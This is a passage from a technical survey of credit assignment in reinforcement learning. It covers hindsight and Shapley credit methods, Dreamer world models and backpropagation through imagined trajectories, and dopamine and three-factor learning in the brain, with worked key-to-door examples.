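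Later methods simplified the decomposition. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several, including one that fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return, and one that fits only a random subset of steps to save computation. Another gives every step an equal share of the return, which distinguishes between actions only when averaged over attempts. In the key task, taking the key would receive 13/5 = 2.6 on average and leaving it 3/5 = 0.6, so the better action still gets more credit, though the estimates still contain all the noise from the apples.

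### Sending credit to a remembered moment

An agent with a memory has another clue to what mattered, namely what it looks up. Hung and colleagues built temporal value transport on this idea. Their agent stores a record of each step and retrieves old records as it goes. When it retrieves the record of step $k$ strongly enough at a later step $t$, the algorithm adds some of the value the agent now expects to the reward at step $k$:

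$$r_k \leftarrow r_k + \alpha V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share transported. Suppose the agent recalls, just before it reaches the door, that it took the key, and at the door it expects a reward of 10. Taking the key then earns an extra reward of up to 10, and the steps in between earn no extra reward, however many there are.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that adding this extra reward to the real one may change the best policy. With $\alpha = 1$, taking the key would appear to be worth 23 instead of 13. If the agent could instead walk away at the start for an immediate reward of 15, that would be the better choice, but the transported value would make it look worse. The method also credits whatever step the agent retrieves, whether or not that step caused anything.

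Raposo and colleagues' *synthetic returns* learn the link from the rewards themselves. A network tries to predict each reward from the current state plus a sum of contributions from all earlier states:

$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k)$$

The term $b$ predicts the part of the reward that the present state accounts for, and the gate $g$ switches the contributions of past states on or off. The agent receives the contribution $c(s_k)$ as a bonus when it reaches $s_k$. If the door's appearance doesn't reveal whether the agent has the key, the network can predict the reward only by assigning a contribution of about 10 to the state where the agent takes it. IMPALA had failed to learn the key task consistently, but it succeeded with this bonus. It also learned the Atari game Skiing 25 times faster than the best published method of the time. If the key stays in view, however, $b$ can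 predict the reward by itself, and taking the key may get no credit.

Synthetic returns also detect association rather than causation. Suppose the door worked only half the time and a lamp at step 2 showed whether it would work. Synthetic returns would assign the lamp a large contribution, although the agent did nothing to turn it on. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) likewise criticize RUDDER and other methods that learn credit from sequences for mixing the agent's influence with luck.

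These additions help an agent credit earlier steps, which a good memory alone does not do. The transformer agents that failed the active maze in the 2023 tests by Ni and colleagues had access to a record of the decisive step, but their learning rule gave them no direct way to credit it.

### Working backwards from the outcome

A detective who finds a door unlocked revises the odds that someone had a key. *Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same reasoning. It trains a model to guess which action the agent took in state $s$, given a later outcome $u$, and divides the answer by the probability the agent gave that action beforehand:

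$$\frac{P(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)}$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The left side is convenient to learn because predicting past actions is a supervised task. The right side measures how much more likely the outcome becomes if the agent takes this action, which is the quantity needed to assign credit.

Meulemans and colleagues subtract one from the ratio and call the result a *contribution coefficient*, $w(s,a,u)$. Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis or COCOA, uses it in place of the discount factor. For the first choice in the key task the coefficients are:

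| Later reward | Chance that the agent took the key, given this reward | Ratio for taking it | Weight for taking it | Weight for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at the door | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 from an apple | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The apples drop out because they say nothing about the first choice. Apart from a separate term for the reward at the same step, which is zero here, the policy update is

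$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta} \sum_k w(s,a,u_k)\, r_k$$

The sum covers every action, including the one the agent didn't take. With the logistic policy used earlier, the derivative is +0.25 for taking the key and −0.25 for leaving it. An attempt with the key changes $\theta$ by α(0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10) = 5α, and an attempt without it leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The average change is 2.5α, which is α times the correct slope.

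In so short a task, COCOA is still noisier than REINFORCE with an accurate baseline, even though it removes the noise from the apples. COCOA's update is 5α half the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5α, compared with 0.9α for REINFORCE. But REINFORCE's noise grows with the number of apples, while COCOA's stays the same. The two methods are equally noisy at 25 apple steps, and at 90 steps REINFORCE has a standard deviation of 4.7α. This fits the results of Meulemans and colleagues in a one-dimensional key-to-door task. As they moved the door further from the key, COCOA kept performing well while the original hindsight method and standard algorithms got worse.

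#### How much to say about the outcome

The original method conditioned on future *states*, and it fails in the key task because every state after step 1 shows whether the agent has the key. The hindsight model can infer from any apple step that the agent took the key, so the ratio is 2 for the apple rewards too. In the sample attempt with a return of 14, taking the key gets a credit of 28 and leaving it gets 0, so the update is 0.25 × 28α = 7α, the same as REINFORCE with no baseline.

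Meulemans and colleagues proved that this always happens when each sequence of actions leads to its own distinct state. Camera images come close to that condition, since almost any movement changes the picture a little. To avoid the problem, the researchers describe an outcome only by its reward. For a simplified case with one decision and one final reward, they proved that updates become less noisy as the description reveals less about earlier actions, as long as it still determines the reward.

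A description can also be too coarse. If the door gave a reward of 2, like a good apple, the two could not be told apart by reward alone. An agent with the key would collect 2.5 rewards of 2 on average and an agent without it 1.5, so each reward of 2 would get a weight of 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 for taking the key. The average credit would still be right, but the noise from the apples would return. COCOA can separate such cases by using a learned description of the object that gave the reward.

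#### When hindsight misleads

The ratio reveals a cause only because the agent chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the state. Its choices work like the coin tosses that assign patients to treatments in a medical trial. Records of someone else's behaviour may lack this property. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that it can then be impossible to tell from the records even whether an action raises or lowers the reward.

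Suppose a demonstrator can see a coin that the learning agent can't. The demonstrator pulls the right lever on heads and the left lever on tails, and every pull pays 1. The records would be identical whether the right lever always pays and the left pays only on tails, or the left always pays and the right pays only on heads. Choosing right over left would gain the agent 0.5 on average in the first case and lose it 0.5 in the second, but no amount of this data would show which case is true.

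The agent must also try each action. If it always takes the key, the ratio for leaving the key is zero divided by zero. Rare outcomes cause a similar but milder problem. If a reward of an unusual size has occurred only once, after a step to the left, a flexible model may predict that only a step to the left can produce it.

The model also can't safely learn from old attempts, because the correct probabilities change whenever the policy does, as Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*. Suppose the agent's probability of taking the key has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, but the model still gives 0.5 after an apple. The ratio is then 0.56 and the weight −0.44, so the reward from every good apple counts against taking the key. A partial remedy is to have the model start from the current policy's probabilities and learn only a correction, so that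 the weight is zero when the correction is zero.

Ramesh and colleagues also found a flaw in COCOA. It weights later rewards by their coefficients but credits a reward in the *same* step by plain REINFORCE. In the apple example, whatever the agent does at step 3 gets credit for the apple at step 3. They tested this in a 50-step task where only the first action matters. The right choice gives a reward of 0.02 at the end and the wrong one gives −0.02. The other steps give −0.08 or 0.12 at random, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to the total reward. Even with a perfect hindsight model, COCOA learned far more slowly than a version that also weights immediate rewards. With learned models, the corrected version again did best, followed by COCOA and then the actor-critic methods.

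### Keeping the luck fixed

A learner can also try to subtract the luck from the whole return, instead of working out which rewards an action influenced. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* does this with a baseline that depends on the future. A network summarises what happened after the action and predicts the return from that summary. In the key task, the ideal summary is the apple total. If the apples gave a reward of 4, an average agent would expect a return of 4 + 5 = 9. An attempt with the key that returns 14 therefore gives the key a credit of 14 − 9 = 5.

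The summary must not reveal the action. If it included the reward at the door, the baseline would be 14 and the credit would be zero. The method therefore penalises summaries from which the action could be guessed, but the requirement is hard to enforce. In a one-step task with very noisy rewards, Kim and colleagues found that the resulting bias was almost nine times the size of the true gradient.

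Their own method replays a finished attempt with different actions but the same chance events, and uses the average return of the replays as the baseline. At the same noise level, this cut the variance of the gradient to about a fiftieth of REINFORCE's. But the replays require either a simulator that can repeat its random events or a learned model that can simulate them.

### Dividing a joint result

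All these methods judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour at the other steps. When several actions succeed only together, this leaves open how to split the result among them. Suppose the agent must take a key and open a door to collect a reward of 10, and also taking a bag would raise the reward to 16. The bag is worthless by itself. Skipping the key would lose all 16, as would leaving the door closed, and skipping the bag would lose 6. Those losses add up to 38, more than twice the reward of 16.

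The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, solves this by adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds:

| Order | Key adds | Door adds | Bag adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door, bag | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Key, bag, door | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Door, key, bag | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Door, bag, key | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Bag, key, door | 0 | 16 | 0 |
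| Bag, door, key | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **7** | **7** | **2** |

The shares add up to 16. Interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part that never adds anything, such as a step to the left, gets zero. In general, with $T$ parts and $f(Z)$ standing for what a set of parts $Z$ achieves, part $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{Z \not\ni i} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{i\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

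The cost is the number of sets. Three parts have 8 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 100 have more than 10³⁰.

Li and colleagues use sampling to make this computationally feasible. Their algorithm picks a random set of steps in a finished attempt, replays the attempt in a simulator with new actions at those steps, and compares the returns. Each replay updates the estimates for all the steps. They proved that replacing the original rewards with these shares leaves the best policy unchanged.

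Researchers tested the Shapley method on a 100-step task with two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets 1 or 0, and on the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides. Without extra noise, several older methods did as well or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the Shapley method beat ten others, including RUDDER, synthetic returns, COCOA and PPO. In a second task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while every step offered a smaller reward for giving up. All methods started with one recorded success. The others failed at 15 steps or more, while the Shapley method kept learning on longer chains if it also replayed important stretches more often.

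It needed 16 simulated replays per attempt to do so, which cancelled its advantage in total computation. It also did worse on the longest chains, because changing a few actions at random nearly always breaks the sequence. It requires a simulator that can restart from any state, and even then luck doesn't always cancel out, because the algorithm reuses a chance event only if the replay is in the same state with the same action. In the key task, an agent without the key is in a different state throughout, so its replay would draw new apples. Comparing one attempt with the key to one replay without it would therefore give a difference averaging 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

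Li and colleagues argue that the first action deserves more credit in a successful "skill" attempt than in a lucky one. But under the random policy they use for this comparison, both branches return 0.5 on average, so choosing either branch has an advantage of zero. This again shows that explaining a reward is different from improving a policy.

The explanation also depends on what counts as normal behaviour. On a 13-step route through a small room with a key and a locked door, nearly every step got similar credit when the reference policy was random moves, because any mistake could spoil the route. When the reference policy was an agent that already knew how to walk to the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit. It went instead to picking up the key, opening the door and the detour in the first room.

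### What has replaced what

None of these methods has displaced the standard ones. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested several of them on a 43-step key-to-door task. After about two million steps, ordinary PPO succeeded in 98.1 per cent of attempts and their own method, with a learned model supplying the replays, in 98.2 per cent. COCOA's results varied much more from run to run. But on a task with several overlapping delayed choices, Kim and colleagues' method reached 99.99 per cent and outperformed all the others, including PPO.

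Ramesh and colleagues tested more systematically when each method works, using a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, and random rewards arrive until the fruit lands. When the paddle froze after 4 of the 39 steps and the noise was high, the actor-critic method failed almost completely and the corrected hindsight method did well. With a third of that noise, the actor-critic method was best at nearly every delay. It was also best by a wide margin at Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a spacecraft gets prompt rewards for its speed, tilt and contact with the ground. The researchers suspect that each reward had too many influences for the hindsight model to identify which action was responsible.

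Explicit credit estimates therefore help when long delays and irrelevant rewards occur together. Both are common when a language model works through a long task. Zhang's survey of methods up to July 2026 includes versions of hindsight credit and Shapley values for such tasks.

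## How does credit reach the internal states of a learned world model?

Many agents first learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. The model condenses each situation into an internal list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and the agent learns the value of these states instead of the value of its observations. The agent can then also assign credit to earlier moments by practising on imagined trajectories, or by using calculus to trace a predicted reward back through the model's predictions.

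### The parts of a world model

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn in this way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its main parts would do the following in the key task:

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Turns an observation into a short code, which joins a running memory of earlier steps to form the latent state | A picture becomes "step 2, holding the key" |
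| Dynamics predictor | Predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, without seeing the next observation | "Step 3, holding the key" |
| Reward predictor | Predicts the reward in a latent state | 10 at the door with the key |
| Critic | Estimates the value of a latent state | 13 at step 2 with the key |
| Actor | Chooses an action from the latent state | Take the key |
| Decoder | Reconstructs the observation from the latent state | The picture again |

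Real latent states have no such labels. The model learns what they represent during training, mostly by reconstructing and predicting observations. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, stopping either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping its latent states. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. In an agent like this, reward mainly attaches value to concepts the model formed for other reasons.

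### Credit spreads to whatever the model represents alike

A critic that takes latent states as input gives the same value to every situation with the same latent state, so a reward can change the values of situations the agent has never encountered. If the agent instead stores a separate value for every observation, a reward changes only the values of situations the agent has encountered.

Suppose the agent has only found brass keys, and its latent state contains a number that is 1 when it holds a key and 0 when it doesn't. The critic learns to add 10 to the value whenever that number is 1. The agent then picks up a steel key for the first time. If the encoder also sets the number to 1 for this key, the value immediately rises by 10, to 13, although no steel key has ever led to a reward.

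If steel keys open the door too, this saves the agent from learning the same lesson twice. If they don't, the agent reaches the door expecting 10 and gets 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the critic halves the value it adds for holding a key, so brass keys also lose half their credit. If half of all keys are steel, the critic's estimate at step 2 will hover around 8, when the right answer is 13 for brass and 3 for steel. More training of the critic can't fix this. The encoder has to start distinguishing the metals, which it may do because the reward predictor makes errors at the door until it does. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a related account of how concepts acquire valence, his term for what makes a thought attractive or aversive.)

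### Backpropagation as structural credit assignment

A network with two connections in a row is enough to show how backpropagation divides credit. The first connection multiplies its input by 0.5 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so the network predicts a value of 3 for an input of 2. If the actual return is 10, the prediction is 7 too low.

Raising the second connection by 0.01 would raise the prediction by 0.01, while raising the first by the same amount would raise it by 0.06, because the input doubles the change and the second connection triples it. Backpropagation calculates both effects in one pass from the output to the input, multiplying the derivatives along the way. The update then changes the first connection six times as much as the second.

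An imagined trajectory is a deeper network of the same kind, since each predicted latent state is the input for the next prediction. The effect of an early latent state $s_1$ on a predicted reward $\hat r_T$ is again a product of derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial \hat r_T}{\partial s_1} = \frac{\partial \hat r_T}{\partial s_T}\cdot\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_3}{\partial s_2}\cdot\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}$$

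This turns the temporal problem into a structural one, because an earlier moment is now just an earlier layer. To train the policy, the algorithm also needs the effect of each policy parameter $\theta$. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) builds this up one step at a time:

$$\frac{d s_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{d s_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{d a_t}{d\theta}$$

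The first term carries forward the effects of earlier actions, and the second adds the effect of the current one.

Long products of derivatives are unstable. If the derivative at every step is 0.9, the product after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If it is 1.1, the product is about 117, roughly 23,000 times larger. Discounting also shrinks credit with distance, but a designer chooses the discount factor, whereas these derivatives depend on what the network learned. In a real model each derivative is a matrix, so credit can vanish for some features of the latent state and explode for others.

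### Following the gradient or sampling

The agent can instead treat the model as a simulator, imagining many trajectories and applying REINFORCE to them with the critic's estimate as the baseline. This requires no derivatives of the model's predictions, but REINFORCE's gradient estimates are noisy. Backpropagation provides much more information per trajectory because it calculates the direction in which to adjust every action.

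A model's gradient can be wrong even when its predictions are good. Suppose a model's error is 0.01 × sin(1000x), where x is the agent's action. Its prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 10. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes gradient methods as highly sensitive to how faithful the model is.

Discrete choices cause another difficulty. The agent in the key task either takes the key or leaves it, so one can't calculate the effect of making the action slightly larger. A common workaround is the *straight-through gradient*, which uses the sampled choice to make the prediction but calculates derivatives as if the choice were its probability. This estimate has little noise but is biased. REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate, though only with respect to the imagined world.

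Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, tried both approaches in DreamerV2. REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari games, which have discrete actions, and backpropagation worked substantially better on simulated robots, which have continuous ones. The Dreamer series has gradually moved from one to the other:

| Version | How the policy learns from imagined trajectories |
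|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Backpropagation through the model |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | REINFORCE for Atari, backpropagation for continuous control |
| DreamerV3, preprint (2023) | REINFORCE for discrete actions, backpropagation for continuous ones |
| DreamerV3, *Nature* (2025) | REINFORCE for all actions |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Sampled trajectories, using only the sign of each advantage |

The preprint version of DreamerV3, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), backpropagates policy gradients through imagination for continuous actions, but the version in *Nature* does not. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as using this method, which is correct only for continuous actions in the preprint.

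### What the Dreamer agents achieved

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which learned 20 simulated control tasks from images. It averaged a score of 823 after 5 million steps, while the best agent without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million. A version without a critic was much more sensitive to the length of the imagined trajectories, because it ignored all rewards after the end of each trajectory.

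DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and matched or beat specialised algorithms on most of the benchmarks. In the video game Minecraft, it had to obtain 12 items in sequence, ending with a diamond, in attempts of up to 36,000 steps. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, while the standard algorithms PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow never found one. The researchers had made the game somewhat easier by making blocks break faster and providing simple commands for crafting.

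DreamerV3 imagines only 16 steps at a time, so credit over longer periods has to pass through the critic. With its discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 10,000 steps away counts less than a trillionth as much. An action that far back, such as chopping the first tree, gets practically no credit for the diamond. The agent can still learn to chop trees because it also gets rewards for the earlier items.

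Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it play the game during training. A transformer first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards for 20 tasks. In the last stage, the agent practised inside the model, and training changed only the small output networks for the policy and the value. The transformer was frozen, so reward at this stage could change what the agent did in a latent state but not what the state represented. Training the whole transformer helped slightly but took more computation.

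Dreamer 4's learning rule ignores the size of an advantage, so +5 counts the same as +0.1. This keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating training, but the rule may also reinforce an action that does badly on average. For example, if an action's advantage is +1 nine times out of ten and −20 the tenth time, its average is −1.1, yet the rule may still reinforce it because most of its advantages are positive.

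The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items. However, because a fixed list of prompts gave Dreamer 4 one intermediate task at a time, the experiment didn't test credit assignment over a whole hour.

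### Do transformers preserve the gradient?

Backpropagation through a model would be more useful if the gradient carried across more time steps. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* that the usual kind of transformer world model doesn't help with this, even though attention connects distant moments directly.

That kind of model predicts each state from all earlier states and actions, then uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones. The first state therefore affects the last one both directly and through every possible chain of states in between. Suppose each state has a direct effect of 0.1 on every later state. After 50 steps, the first state's direct effect is still 0.1, but its total effect, including the chains, is 0.1 × 1.1⁴⁹, or about 10.7. Ma and colleagues call these chains "circuitous gradient paths" and prove that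 the gradient can grow exponentially with the number of steps even if the transformer's own derivatives are bounded.

Their alternative predicts every state from only the starting state and the sequence of actions. No prediction becomes an input, so the detours disappear. For one layer of attention, they proved that the gradient grows at worst with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps multiplies this upper bound by eight.

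They tested this on a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. The agent chose the starting angle and got a reward for how close the pendulum ended up to a target. The simulator's true gradient exploded as the trajectory got longer. The actions-only model learned a smoother relationship between angle and reward, and following its gradient led to better policies than following the simulator's. An exact derivative gives the effect of a tiny change, which in a chaotic system can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

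On eight further control tasks, only the actions-only transformer continued to perform well over more than 100 steps. The usual transformer did no better than a simple model that predicts one step at a time. But the tasks had few variables, and the theory assumes a known reward function and an environment without randomness. In a random environment, an actions-only model gets no information about which chance events have occurred, so it has to average over them.

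Recent work in robotics has mostly backpropagated over short horizons. *SuperMimic* (2026) trains a humanoid robot's controller by backpropagating through 32 imagined steps and uses a critic to estimate later rewards. *Myodyssey* (2026) uses the same horizon for a simulated body driven by muscles. It limits each imagined trajectory's gradient to ten times the median size so that a few trajectories don't dominate the update. Other papers try to reduce the number of derivatives that are multiplied together. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts several steps at once, and *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict distant states directly.

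### Planning backwards from a surprise

A model can also spread credit without gradients. When a reward is surprising, the agent can look up which states lead to the rewarding one and update those first. *Prioritized sweeping* (1993) does this with a table of how often each action in each state has led to each next state. The agent uses the table to update values between its real actions (*Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, 2017). When one state's value changes, the algorithm puts the states that lead to it in a queue, with those likely to change most at the front. It then recalculates the value of the state at the front, adds that state's predecessors to the queue, and repeats.

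In the key task without apples, prioritized sweeping uses the first reward of 10 to raise the value at the door, then at step 4, and so on back to the key. This takes one attempt, while one-step temporal-difference learning takes five. Prioritized sweeping can also credit states that weren't part of the successful attempt. If the agent once picked up a spare key but never reached the door, the spare key gains value as soon as it leads, in the model, to a state that now has a high value. An eligibility trace can't do this because it covers only the current attempt.

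With 1,000 states and four actions, the table has four million entries, although most are empty if each action leads to only a few states. Updating a value normally means going through every possible next state. In *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, van Seijen and Sutton (2013) reduced the computation per update by using only one next state at a time.

A table is useless for camera images because they almost never repeat exactly. The agent instead needs a *backward model*, a network that predicts which states and actions could have led to the current state. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) gives the lack of such models as the main reason backward search has received much less attention than forward search. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) discusses their use for credit assignment and notes that planning in the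 brain may also run in both directions, a possibility relevant to replay in the hippocampus.

Like the models used in hindsight credit assignment, a backward model goes out of date when the policy changes. A policy change doesn't alter the result of an action in a given state, so a forward model stays valid and can keep learning from old attempts.

An agent can learn to plan backwards without an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined one such agent, which had learned to push boxes onto targets. The agent's internal activity contained plans that often grew backwards, from a target towards a box.

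### When the model is wrong

All these methods assign credit according to the model's predictions, so an error in the model can assign credit to the wrong state. Suppose that in the key task, each step the model predicts has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly removing the key from the agent's possession. After four steps, the agent still has the key in only 66 per cent of imagined trajectories, and the key's apparent contribution falls from 10 to 6.6. With 90 apple steps, it falls below 0.001.

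A model can also predict events that wouldn't happen. If it wrongly predicts that stepping left produces a key, stepping left gets credit for the imagined reward at the door. More training on imagined experience makes this worse, because the policy learns to step left more often. Backward models can be safer. If one predicts a predecessor that doesn't exist, the credit goes to a state the agent will never visit. A wrong prediction does harm only if the predicted predecessor is a real state that doesn't lead to the reward.

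Such errors are common. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several models of Minecraft. The player completed five in Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures that nobody had built, so an agent practising there could get credit for a wall it never finished. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

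The usual precaution is to keep imagined trajectories short and start them from recorded situations. If each predicted step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, 85 per cent of 16-step trajectories are free of errors, but almost no 1,000-step ones are. DreamerV3 also trains its critic on recorded rewards, though it gives them less weight than imagined ones. Both measures rely more on the critic's estimates of later reward, and errors in those estimates can also build up over long delays.

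Dreamer 4 can't correct its world model by playing, so it has other safeguards. A penalty keeps its policy close to what human players did, where the model has the most data. The model also learns to predict the future from a random sample of the recordings, because a sample chosen for its successes would make it overestimate the chance of success. The part that makes these predictions doesn't receive the agent's task as input. Otherwise it might learn that players who set out to mine iron usually end up with iron, and predict success whatever the agent did.

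The opposite error is a model whose predictions depend too little on actions. If it predicts the same future whether the agent takes the key or leaves it, taking the key gets no credit. *ActSWM* (2026) therefore requires distinguishable predictions for actions with different consequences, and requires that the action can be inferred from the change in the latent state.

Agents that can act in the real environment can correct the model more directly, by trying the actions that score well in it and retraining it on the results. *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026) updates the model after every 64 steps of new experience from a full physics simulator, so that it stays accurate in the states the current policy visits. In robotics, *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) lists several systems that collect corrective experience in this way,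 and others that filter out bad predictions before the policy learns from them.

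## How do brain cells link a reward to what they did seconds earlier?

Animals also learn from rewards that can come seconds after the movement that earned them, although an impulse in a neuron lasts only milliseconds. Two mechanisms seem to explain this. Neurons that release the chemical dopamine respond to rewards with a signal much like a prediction error, and synapses, the connections between neurons, keep a brief trace of recent activity. Dopamine and similar chemicals can turn that trace into a lasting change.

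### Dopamine and prediction error

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys that were learning to expect drops of fruit juice. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that the recordings resembled the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, which is the reward plus the change in predicted value. If the juice is worth 10 and the monkey can't foresee the cue, the errors are:

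| Situation | Error at the cue | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 10 − 0 = +10 |
| After learning | 10 − 0 = +10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| After learning, but no juice comes | 10 − 0 = +10 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The neurons followed this pattern. Before learning, they fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons fired the burst at this cue and did not respond to the juice. When the experimenters withheld the juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, describe the match as exceptional.

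In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) point out that in later recordings, some dopamine neurons went silent at an expected reward, while others responded as strongly as they had before learning.

### Blocking

Psychologists had evidence for error-driven learning long before these recordings. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then gave them electric shocks after a noise, a light or both. A frightened rat stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear of the light with a ratio that is 0 if the rat stops completely and 0.5 if the light makes no difference.

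| First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 shocks after noise and light together | 0.05 |
| 16 shocks after the noise | 8 shocks after noise and light together | 0.45 |
| 24 shocks after the noise | None | 0.44 |

The first two groups experienced the same eight pairings of light and shock, but only the first learned to fear the light. The second group, which had already learned that the noise predicted a shock, reacted to the light about as little as rats that had never experienced it with a shock. This effect is called *blocking*. If the rats had simply given credit to whatever came just before the shock, both groups would have learned to fear the light equally.

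Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 by proposing that all the cues present share one prediction error. Suppose the shock has a size of 10 and each cue's prediction changes by a quarter of the error. In untrained rats, the predictions for noise and light each rise by 2.5 on the first trial and 1.25 on the second, and settle at 5. If the noise already predicts 10, the error is zero and the light gains nothing. The rule thus gives a redundant cue no credit, but it can't determine which cue caused the shock. If the light caused the shock and the noise merely accompanied it, a rat trained on the noise first would still ignore the light.

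Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether dopamine could supply the missing error. They repeated the blocking design in rats, using sugar water as the reward, and activated dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived in the second stage. The rats then learned about the cue they would otherwise have ignored. Similar stimulation also unblocks learning that one neutral cue follows another, with no reward involved, so dopamine may help animals learn a model of the world as well as value.

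### The three-factor rule

A burst of dopamine reaches a great many synapses at once, and only a few of them had anything to do with the reward. The *three-factor rule* is the leading proposal for how the right ones change. The first two factors are activity in the neuron that sends a signal across the synapse and activity in the neuron that receives it. When they coincide, they set a temporary tag at that synapse, the biological version of an eligibility trace. The third factor is a later chemical signal, which changes only the tagged synapses. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule as

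$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\, f(x)\, g(y) - \frac{e}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e\,M$$

$x$ and $y$ describe the sending and receiving neurons, $f$ and $g$ set how much each contributes, and $\eta$ scales the result. The tag $e$ fades over a time $\tau$. The synapse's strength $w$ changes only while the tag and the third factor $M$ are both present. If $M$ is a prediction error, this rule is close to TD(λ), but with a tag at every synapse instead of a trace for every state.

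The best value of $\tau$ depends on how long actions take. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle three times and succeeds on the third attempt. Suppose the attempts happen 3, 2 and 1 seconds before the milk arrives. The remaining tags are then:

| Fading time τ | First attempt | Second attempt | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |
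| 1 s | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10 s | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The baby learns practically nothing with the shortest tag, while the failed attempts get almost as much credit as the successful one with the longest. Years before anyone could measure these tags, theorists had therefore predicted that they should last about 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions.

### Measuring the tag

Yagishita and colleagues (2014) made the first direct measurement in the striatum, a region that helps to select actions and receives a lot of dopamine. They worked on single *spines*, the tiny bumps on a neuron that receive its inputs. They released the transmitter glutamate at a spine to imitate an incoming signal, then immediately made the neuron fire three times. They did this ten times within a second, then used light to trigger dopamine release for 0.3 seconds. They repeated the whole procedure 15 times and measured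 the spine's volume, which indicates the strength of the synapse.

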